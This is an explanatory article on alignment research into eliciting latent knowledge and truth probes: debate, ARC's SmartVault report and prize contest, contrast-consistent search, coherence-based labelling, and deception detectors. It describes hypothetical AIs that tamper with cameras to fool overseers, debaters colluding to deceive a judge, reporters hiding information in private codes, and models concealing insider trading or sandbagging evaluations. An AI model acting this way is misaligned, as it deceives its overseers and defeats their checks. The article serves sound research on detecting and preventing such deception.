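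But play that has stopped changing isn't necessarily optimal. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also warn that two copies of an already misaligned model could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude. As a mild test, they prompted Alice to give wrong answers, and training with the reward removed this behavior. But a learned aim might be harder to train away than an instruction in a prompt.

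A last experiment shows a more basic difficulty on these problems, which is training the policy to convince the judge of the truth. The experimenters froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. He learned to label her solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct label. The experimenters suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade.

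## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Debate training depends on what the models say and whether the judge believes it. Eliciting latent knowledge is an attempt to get the truth from a model's internal computation instead. Christiano turned to it after looking for obstacles to debate and similar methods, because he came to think the most severe difficulties would remain even if those methods worked. So in their 2021 report, he and his colleagues assume that debate works about as well as anyone could hope, and look for what could still go wrong.

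Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and mechanical devices too complicated for people to operate. As in Christiano's earlier camera example, a network called the predictor predicts the footage that each sequence of actions would produce, and an AI carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people would rate highest. Some sequences end with the diamond stolen and a picture of it in front of the lens. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to take the theft into account, so its activations contain latent knowledge, meaning information that the footage doesn't show.

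### Two reporters

The reporter is a second output attached to the predictor. It reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't supply reliable answers for cases they can't judge, so the builder's first proposal is to train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault, and hope that it also answers the hard ones honestly.

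The breaker describes a world where the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others, and probabilities for each dependence. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". Training could then produce either of two reporters:

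- The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and converts its position into human terms.
- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | What the footage shows | Label people would give | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
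| A robber walks out with the diamond | The theft | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber clumsily covers the lens with a picture and takes the diamond | The picture going up | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The same, but too skilfully to see | The diamond | Safe (wrong) | Gone | Safe |

The two reporters give the same answers in the first three cases, so collecting more cases like these doesn't favour either of them. They differ in the fourth case, which people can't label correctly. If a case like it gets into the training data by accident, its label will be wrong, and the human simulator will have the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside because they expect careful labelling to make them rare. But if the direct translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, labelling would have to keep the error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

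Even with perfect labels, the human simulator may be easier to learn. It needs a model of how people interpret footage, whose size doesn't depend on the predictor, while the direct translator has to handle however many variables the predictor uses. The report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. A simulator needs only a model of how the objects behave, but a translator also has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each one. If the objects are large enough, the translator is more complicated.

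### Better labels

So far, the labels record only what someone watching the footage would conclude. The builder next proposes that someone with inside information write them. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. A viewer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this viewer now gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

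The breaker replies with a better simulator that checks all hundred flaws. It matches every label the operator writes, because the operator is also a person and uses tricks that people can understand. Later, the AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human has discovered. The simulator still answers that the diamond is safe.

The builder then gives the labellers AI assistants, trained by debate or a similar method, to do research and explain the results. With enough help, people would learn about the transistors. But the assistants need computing power, and a solution can't require much more of it than training the AI without the solution, or developers will be tempted to skip it. Gradient descent may also learn some things with far less computation than research that people can follow. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold could take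 much less computation to train than one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The breaker therefore describes a world where the available computing power runs out before people have learned everything the predictor has. Training could then produce a simulator of a very well-informed person, whom the AI can still fool.

### When the AI has no concept of a diamond

To close this gap, the builder could use imitative generalization, in which gradient descent finds the changes to the human Bayes net that would let people predict the footage best. The breaker answers that the best net might have no variable for diamonds or robbers, so people could use it to predict footage but not to label anything else.

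Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification. An ontology is the set of concepts that a person or model uses to describe the world. The task is to find out how the AI's concepts correspond to human ones without a list of matching pairs.

In one illustration from Christiano and colleagues, people believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the reporter should say that there was miasma, because something real produced the pattern that people use the word for. If a poisoner targeted the guests instead, it should say that there wasn't, even though people would see the same pattern. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't use this case to defeat a proposal, because the idea of miasma is too vague to give clear answers, while the question of whether a diamond is in a vault is much clearer.

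The report's main concern is that the AI may think in a tangle of learned patterns that nobody would recognise as concepts. It treats a tidier mismatch, such as people thinking in solid objects and the AI in atoms, as less likely. People might quickly recognise a correct correspondence between the AI's patterns and human concepts if someone proposed it. But a worst-case solution needs a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any model the breaker can describe, and the report doesn't offer one.

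### Penalties on the reporter

Labels don't distinguish the two reporters, so the builder looks at how they work instead. Training can minimise the loss on the questions plus λ times a penalty, where the penalty measures some property of the reporter and λ sets its weight. When both reporters answer every training question correctly, training favours the one with the lower penalty.

Penalising complexity can favour the human simulator over the translator. The penalty seems promising because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but in the Game of Life example the translator can be even more complicated.

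The builder could penalise computing time instead. The simulator has to reason through the human model for every question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the lookup could take longer than simulating a person. This counterexample is less secure than the others. If some training questions forced the simulator to solve very hard inference problems, the translator might be faster because it could reuse the predictor's work. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone would find such questions.

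Another penalty applies when the reporter reads activations that the predictor computes late. The simulator needs the footage, which the predictor can compute only after it has determined whether a theft takes place. The breaker describes a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the robber has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it may still disappear. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point reads fewer activations than an honest one.

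The direct translator also relies on the details of one predictor, while the simulator works with any predictor that outputs footage. The builder could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to secretly giving a Chinese translator a recording in Klingon. A translator who handles it as easily as Chinese must be making things up. The breaker's reporter gets around the test by checking which predictor it has been given. It simulates a person if the predictor is the expected one and gives nonsense answers otherwise.

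The builder can also compare answers across many situations. Suppose some plans access one memory location over and over, which people notice but don't understand. According to the predictor, these plans corrupt the camera 49% of the time and really protect the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. The two reporters describe those cases differently:

| Share of all cases | Direct translator | Human simulator |
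|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond successfully protected | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |

The simulator treats tampering and protection as equally good explanations of the footage, so once it infers one, it rarely infers the other. This makes the two events look strongly negatively correlated, although nothing in the vault connects them. The builder can penalise such suspicious correlations.

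The breaker's last reporter starts from the simulator's answers, looks for pairs that the check would flag as suspiciously related, and changes some of them. This takes extra computation, but the amount depends mostly on the human model, so with a large enough predictor it could still take less than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give honesty a large advantage.

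### What a solution had to do

The report's formal problem starts with a network and the loss used to train it. A solution must produce a new network that performs about as well, runs about as fast and takes about as much computation to train, but can also answer questions. The new network must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another, no matter how training has shaped its internals.

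The requirement is narrow and covers only clear questions about things people already understand. Suppose Bob picks the number 7 at random, but tiny machines in his neurons influence the choice in a way nobody could follow. The reporter may call this chance. But if a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers capitals and makes him say "Paris", the reporter mustn't say that he learned it at school. Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough for safety, because people can work out the harder questions later if AI systems reliably keep them safe and in control.

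Christiano put the chance that the problem has a worst-case solution at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. The group was unsure how much of the remaining difficulty lay in ontology identification. It might be half or a twentieth, because a predictor could also contain learning or planning processes with latent knowledge of their own.

### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a public contest for ELK proposals in January and February 2022, with prizes from $5,000 to $50,000. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win without solving the problem if it survived the known counterexamples, so that the breaker would need a new counterexample. The rules summarised the known ones as nine features of a difficult world. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the contest as mostly a way for ARC to find researchers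 it might hire.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, an outcome forecasters had given a 31% chance in Metaculus' *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022). Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC described a counterexample to each main family of approaches.

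Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest prize listed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, for proposing to require that the reporter's answers change smoothly. In a series of example thefts, a robber covers the camera with a screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. The world has barely changed since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator switches its answer from "gone" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" changes its activations only slightly but greatly changes what they represent, so an honest reporter's answers would also have to change abruptly.

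The most popular winning approach rewarded the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. Honest answers should be more useful for this than a simulated person's beliefs. But a dishonest reporter can agree on a code with the second AI and hide information in details that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Contestants proposed consistency rules to make such codes harder to use. The breaker then had to assume that the rules left some details unconstrained, which could include whether anyone had tampered with the camera.

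Several entrants wanted to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and update the reporter a little each time. The first reporter would probably be honest, because translating a simple predictor is easy, and small updates might keep it honest. The approach fails if a predictor starts predicting in a completely new way. The reporter then has to learn a new translation from scratch, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier.

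The contest drew many newcomers into theoretical alignment work, but the problem remained unsolved. The Alignment Research Center moved on to formalizing the presumption that quantities are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. This work later led to anomaly detection.

### Whether a network knows anything

The requirement depends on what a network "knows", and there may be no fact about that. Its activations are numbers, and someone can read almost anything into them by choosing a complicated enough translation.

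Christiano and colleagues say they have no definition of knowledge and don't expect one before the problem is solved. Instead, they offer signs that a network knows the answer to a question. The question has to be about something in the world with observable effects. Some feature of the network's computation has to track that thing reliably and improve the network's predictions. The network must also be able to predict how people use the relevant words. A predictor meets these conditions for the theft if it correctly forecasts that the picture over the lens will tear and reveal an empty pedestal. Every proposal so far has failed in cases as clear as this one, so Christiano and colleagues think the definition can be debated later.

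This is a good reason to keep playing the builder-breaker game, since a breaker needs only one clear case. It helps less with a guarantee, because proving that a network never withholds what it knows requires defining what counts as knowing. Similarly, when a real model answers wrongly, experimenters have to decide whether it withheld the answer or never knew it.

### Whether a solution would prove too much

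Another argument against the problem starts from the assumption that someone has solved it with a method that has two guarantees. The method never outputs "yes, the diamond is safe" when that is false, and it outputs "yes" in at least one case that people couldn't label. Developers could add the new cases to the labelled set, train a new predictor and run the method again. If there is always a predictor that computes what the next step needs, the process can stop only when the method gives the correct answer in every case.

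Some of those cases would make people rethink their concepts. Suppose surgery turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs work, but its body can't use any food on Earth, so it will starve. Whether to call the dog healthy depends on what people value in a healthy dog. If the same thing happened to a diamond, nobody would care. The labels contained only plain facts, so it is hard to see how the method could have learned which differences matter to people.

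The argument hasn't produced a formal contradiction. Its weakest premise is that a suitable predictor always exists, which is hard to believe once the set includes cases with no clear answer. A reporter could also answer "ambiguous", and the system could choose only plans that get a clear "yes". The process would then stop before it reached every case, which is all the narrow version of the problem requires. But the reporter would still have to recognise which cases are ambiguous, and someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would call the dog healthy without hesitation.

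### Whether the worst case will happen

Even if the problem makes sense, it may never arise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged in its contest announcement that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". One reviewer of ARC's post on the report thought it would be more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster than to reject each one after a single counterexample.

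Eliciting latent knowledge may be easier in practice than in the worst case, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of human concepts. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects an AI's concepts to noticeably match human ones where they serve only to predict the natural world. But the match could weaken as models improve, since a sufficiently powerful predictor might do better without human concepts. Good results with today's models would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive.

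Christiano and colleagues reply that optimists about alignment hope either that honest reporting will turn out to be easy, or that developers can manage with weaker AI systems that people can supervise and use them to find a lasting solution. Theory can help with both by identifying what would make them fail. For example, their counterexamples depend on translation being harder than simulating a person, a condition experimenters can look for.

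Christiano and colleagues also say that if they had to handle a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if even one reported tampering. A reporter that did well in training and then failed would most likely be imitating human beliefs, so a warning that no person would have given deserves attention even when the other reporters disagree. They thought this approach could plausibly work in practice for ontology identification, but would almost certainly fail for large models that had learned to do their own internal planning.

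## Reading truth from a model's activations

The reporter in the latent knowledge problem could be any size, but experimenters have mostly tried linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

### How a linear probe works

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, use a typical procedure:

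1. Collect several hundred statements that people know to be true or false, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India."
2. Feed the model one statement at a time and record one layer's activations at the full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. In LLaMA3-8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Find a direction, meaning a list of 4,096 weights, along which true and false statements separate.
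4. Score a new statement with these weights, and classify it as true if the score is above a threshold.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) on true statements and (1, 2) on false ones. The simplest direction runs from the false average to the true one, so the weights are 2 and −1. The midpoint, (2, 1.5), scores 2 × 2 − 1.5 = 2.5, which can serve as the threshold. A new statement with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the probe classifies it as true. Another common method is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels as well as possible.

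Probing is older than the latent knowledge report. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear classifiers on the activations of image recognition networks, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) recount in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They wanted to measure what information each layer contained. After 2021, researchers began using probes to find out what a model has computed when its output doesn't show it.

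Researchers keep probes simple. As Lee and Kondor (2026) explain in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a powerful probe might learn to solve the task itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has only 4,097 adjustable numbers, including the threshold.

This simplicity also limits what probes can do about the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed. In their hard cases, the direct translator may have to be very complicated. A linear probe works only if the model already represents its estimate of whether a statement is true along something like a single direction, so using one assumes that most of ontology identification is already solved. A probe could also act as a human simulator, even though it is too small to contain a model of human reasoning. Language models learn to predict what people write, so the model may already compute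 what people believe, and a probe could read that just as easily.

### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on human labels can learn the mistakes in those labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using a logical property of truth, which is that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works like this:

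1. Take a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻).
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each set of activations into a probability p between 0 and 1, by minimising the sum of two losses over all the pairs.

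The two losses are:

- consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything. The confidence loss prevents this by requiring one of the probabilities to be close to zero.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
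| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the probe's final probability for "Yes" is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85. The last row has the same loss but gives the opposite answer. The method can therefore sort questions into two groups, but it does not identify which group is "Yes". For their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could help identify the "Yes" group without labels.

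They tested six language models from 2019 to 2021, all weak by today's standards, on ten datasets that covered topics such as film reviews, common sense and reading comprehension. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and correcting for its bias towards one answer. These averages leave out one model because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% for RoBERTa. Logistic regression trained on the activations with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

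The test closest to the latent knowledge problem tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This had a large effect on only one model, UnifiedQA. The accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But Burns and colleagues add in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The unusual prompt may have confused the model rather than led it to give answers it "knew" to be false.

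They chose to treat latent knowledge as an empirical problem that researchers can make progress on with current models, rather than as a worst-case problem. Their method trains without human labels, so errors in those labels can't reward a human simulator. But it assumes that the model can judge whether a statement is true, that it does so while reading, and that a direction in its activations separates true statements from false ones. They didn't test models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable experiment.

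### Other features that satisfy the losses

A person's beliefs are usually consistent too. Someone who is 98% sure that the diamond is safe is 2% sure that it isn't, even if a thief has taken it. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves a much more general version of this objection. Let h be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. A probe that gives x⁺ the probability h and x⁻ the probability 1 − h has a consistency loss of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of its two probabilities is always zero, so its confidence loss is also zero.

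Suppose a film review is enthusiastic and 212 words long, and the prompt adds that someone called Alice thinks it is negative. The paired statements are "It is positive" and "It is negative". Three very different probes fit perfectly:

| What the probe tracks | p("It is positive") | p("It is negative") | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review's sentiment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's opinion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
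| Whether the word count is even | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran the experiment with Alice on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. In the prompt, they described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gave her a randomly assigned opinion, and then asked what "you" think. CCS and two simpler methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. When the researchers instead ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the probes had learned to detect the word.

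The prompt about Alice could almost be read as a request to agree with her, and a model trained to follow instructions showed the effect as clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times, emphatically. The probes might also have detected only whether the last word matched the one in her opinion. A subtler experiment avoids that explanation because Alice gives no opinion on the text in question. The task was to identify the text's topic, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes still gave the wrong answer that Alice would give. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights, so the losses alone don't determine what a probe learns.

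The two losses in CCS may also contribute little to its accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that principal component analysis, which picks the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired activations, reached 70.1% without using either loss. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method and CCS also agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies would predict. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the difficulty to these methods finding whichever difference between the paired statements is most prominent. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the final word, but the next most prominent one needn't be knowledge.

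Burns argued in 2022 that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because tracking the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. They expect further consistency conditions to rule out "Banana" but not the beliefs of a simulated person. CCS can still be accurate on a given dataset, but the losses no longer give a reason to expect accuracy on a new one.

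### Probes trained on known facts

Labels at least let the experimenter specify that the probe should track truth, and several teams returned to using them in 2023. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false sentences about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic. Average accuracy was 83% on one model and 71% on another, OPT-6.7b, where it ranged from 61% for animals to 81% for cities. Asking OPT-6.7b directly did little better than guessing.

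This is the builder's opening proposal from the 2021 report, with a much smaller reporter. It avoids the problem of unwanted features only if the training statements separate truth from everything that usually correlates with it, such as how probable the text is. For example, "Paris is in France" is both true and a common thing to write.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this possibility on LLaMA-2 models with statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", where the false ending is more probable. Probes trained to tell probable text from improbable text did worse than chance on such statements. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better, at least on larger models. For example, a probe trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", was more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings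 of Spanish words.

Earlier probes trained only on affirmative sentences failed on sentences containing "not". Bürger and colleagues explain this with two directions in the model's activations. A general truth direction G points from false to true for every sentence, while a direction P points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones. Relative to the average activation for its topic, a true affirmative sentence lies at about G + P and a true negated one at about G − P. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the direction G + P, so it gives a true negated sentence a score of (G − P)·(G + P) = |G|² − |P|². If G and P are about equally long, true and false negated sentences both score close to zero, and the probe can't tell them apart.

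Training on both kinds of sentence separates G from P. On topics left out of training, a probe built around G was 93.9% accurate, about the same as logistic regression (94.5%) and better than CCS (82.3%). In role-playing scenarios, such as one where an estate agent has to sell a house with a hidden termite problem, the probe correctly classified 95% of 104 clear-cut lies and honest answers, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

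The two directions don't capture every difference between true and false statements. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a new probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it didn't work on other topics. Models evidently also have features that correlate with truth in only one subject, and a probe trained on too narrow a set of statements might pick up one of those.

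All of these labels record facts that people know. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" because they used uncontroversial statements. The direct translator reports what is true and the human simulator reports what is commonly believed, and these differ only in cases like the hidden theft. A probe could therefore score 100% on every dataset described here and still be detecting what is commonly believed rather than what is true.

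### Whether the model uses the direction

An accurate probe might detect something that has no effect on the rest of the model's computation. Christiano and colleagues would not count this as knowledge, because they require a feature to improve the network's predictions. Marks and Tegmark tested for an effect by changing activations while the model was running. They gave the model two statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. At the end of the third statement, they added the probe's direction to the activations if the statement was false, or subtracted it if the statement was true.

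They measured the effect as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements. Suppose the model's probability for TRUE minus its probability for FALSE averages +0.8 on true statements and −0.6 on false ones. If adding the direction raises the false ones to +0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79. A score of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. These are the results for LLaMA-2-13B on Spanish translations, with directions learned from other kinds of text:

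| How they found the direction | False made to look true | True made to look false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, statements about cities | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression, same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| CCS, same statements | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Difference of averages, probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The top three directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the simple difference of averages changed the model's answers much more. This is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction. That something may not be truth, since a direction for probable text (last row) also changed the answers considerably, perhaps because truth and probability are highly correlated (0.95) in these statements. Marks and Tegmark were surprised by this result and couldn't fully explain it.

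More recent work confirms that detecting a property and influencing it are different tasks. Bajwa and Poesio compared the two methods of finding a direction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, logistic regression was better at detection and the difference of averages was better at changing the model's behaviour. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), the results were reversed. An experimenter therefore has to test each direction for both detection and its effect on behaviour.

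### Fine-tuning on a model's own labels

Researchers have also revived the idea of finding truth without labels, this time without a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a whole dataset, search for the most coherent set of labels, and then fine-tune the model on them. They call the search internal coherence maximization. It scores a set of labels D as

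U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. For each example, the model takes all the other examples and their labels as input and assigns a probability to that example's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as correct. α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

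Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions, changing earlier labels where that raises the score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

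Predictability mostly determines which labels the search chooses. The contradiction count mainly stops the search from giving every example the same label, which would also be very predictable. Unlike CCS, the method can identify which label means "true" and which means "false", because those words appear in the prompt.

| Task | Model's own labels | Supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
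| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blog author is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

The supplied labels were correct answers, except in the third task, where they were ordinary human ratings. Wen and colleagues found these results suspiciously good and ran several checks for leakage of the real labels into the training. They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using rewards from a model that had learned only from such self-generated labels. Overall, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

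The blog task is the most relevant to latent knowledge. People guessed the author's gender correctly only about 60% of the time, so a model that imitated their guesses couldn't have reached 80%. The method therefore recovered information from the model that people couldn't reliably infer. But training a model to predict text directly rewards learning about authors, and nobody had tried to hide the answer. The misconceptions task also favours truth over popular belief, but informed people know the right answers, so simulating an informed person would work just as well.

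The method also fails when the concept isn't already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance, because the idea of a good poem has no particular connection to the sun. The method would presumably fail in the same way on the vault AI that has no concept of a diamond. It therefore addresses unreliable human labels but, like probing, assumes that the model already has the right concept.

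*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such training works. It shows that the most coherent behaviour is the one with the shortest description, when the pretrained model determines description length. Maximising coherence is therefore a form of regularisation, which reduces overfitting by favouring simple solutions. The paper argues that a pretrained model gives a tighter worst-case guarantee than any other available measure of simplicity, because the model is the best available approximation of the process that produced its training data.

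That guarantee is much narrower than the one Christiano and colleagues wanted, and the breaker's objection to penalizing complicated reporters also applies to it. If simulating a person is simpler than translating the AI's knowledge, the most coherent labels for the vault footage could be those a deceived viewer would give.

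## Testing probes where a model's words and knowledge differ

The two reporters in the latent knowledge problem agree whenever people know the right answer, so a probe's score on familiar facts can't show which of them it resembles. A decisive test needs cases that meet three conditions at once:

- The model knows the answer.
- Its output says something else.
- The person labelling the case would be fooled by the output.

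These conditions are hard to combine. Experimenters need the true labels to score the probe, so they have to simulate the fooled labeller by withholding some of those labels from the probe's training. It is also hard to show that a model knows an answer it doesn't give, because a model that doesn't know the answer can produce the same output.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained the first two conditions into eight open language models, the largest with 12 billion weights. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. Each copy learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only when its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 37 + 21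 = 58 and accepts 37 + 21 = 68.

In their main test, Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt and correct labels, then applied them to the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe in the main test scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of that gap. When probes did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89%.

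This result depended on the choice of layer. Alice's answers are correct, so a probe trained on them could learn either the truth or whatever the model is about to output. Probes on middle layers mostly learned the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the output and repeated Bob's mistakes. Contrast-consistent search, which trains without labels, recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions and 15% when it used all the questions, including those that nobody could label, even though training on unlabelled cases was supposed to be its advantage.

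These experiments are good evidence that a probe can identify the truth when the model's output is false, even on harder questions. They only partly meet the third condition. Alice is always right, so a probe for what Alice would say gets the same score as a probe for what is true. The fine-tuning also taught the models correct answers to hard questions under Alice's name, which nobody could do for questions beyond human ability.

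### Catching lies

Another kind of probe is designed to detect deception on any subject. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, built the best-known example in 2025. As Bajwa and Poesio describe, both versions in each training pair contain the same unfinished true statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". In one version, the statement follows an instruction to be honest, and in the other, an instruction to be deceptive. The probe is given activations only from the statement, so it can't just detect the word "deceptive". The tests included scenarios in which a model hides insider trading or deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation.

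The Apollo team reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold for flagging a response. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

Cooney and colleagues also questioned whether the models in many such tests were lying at all. They define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to say it as a reflex. They studied seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that the models believed their false statements to be false. This makes both the successes and the failures of earlier detectors hard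 to interpret.

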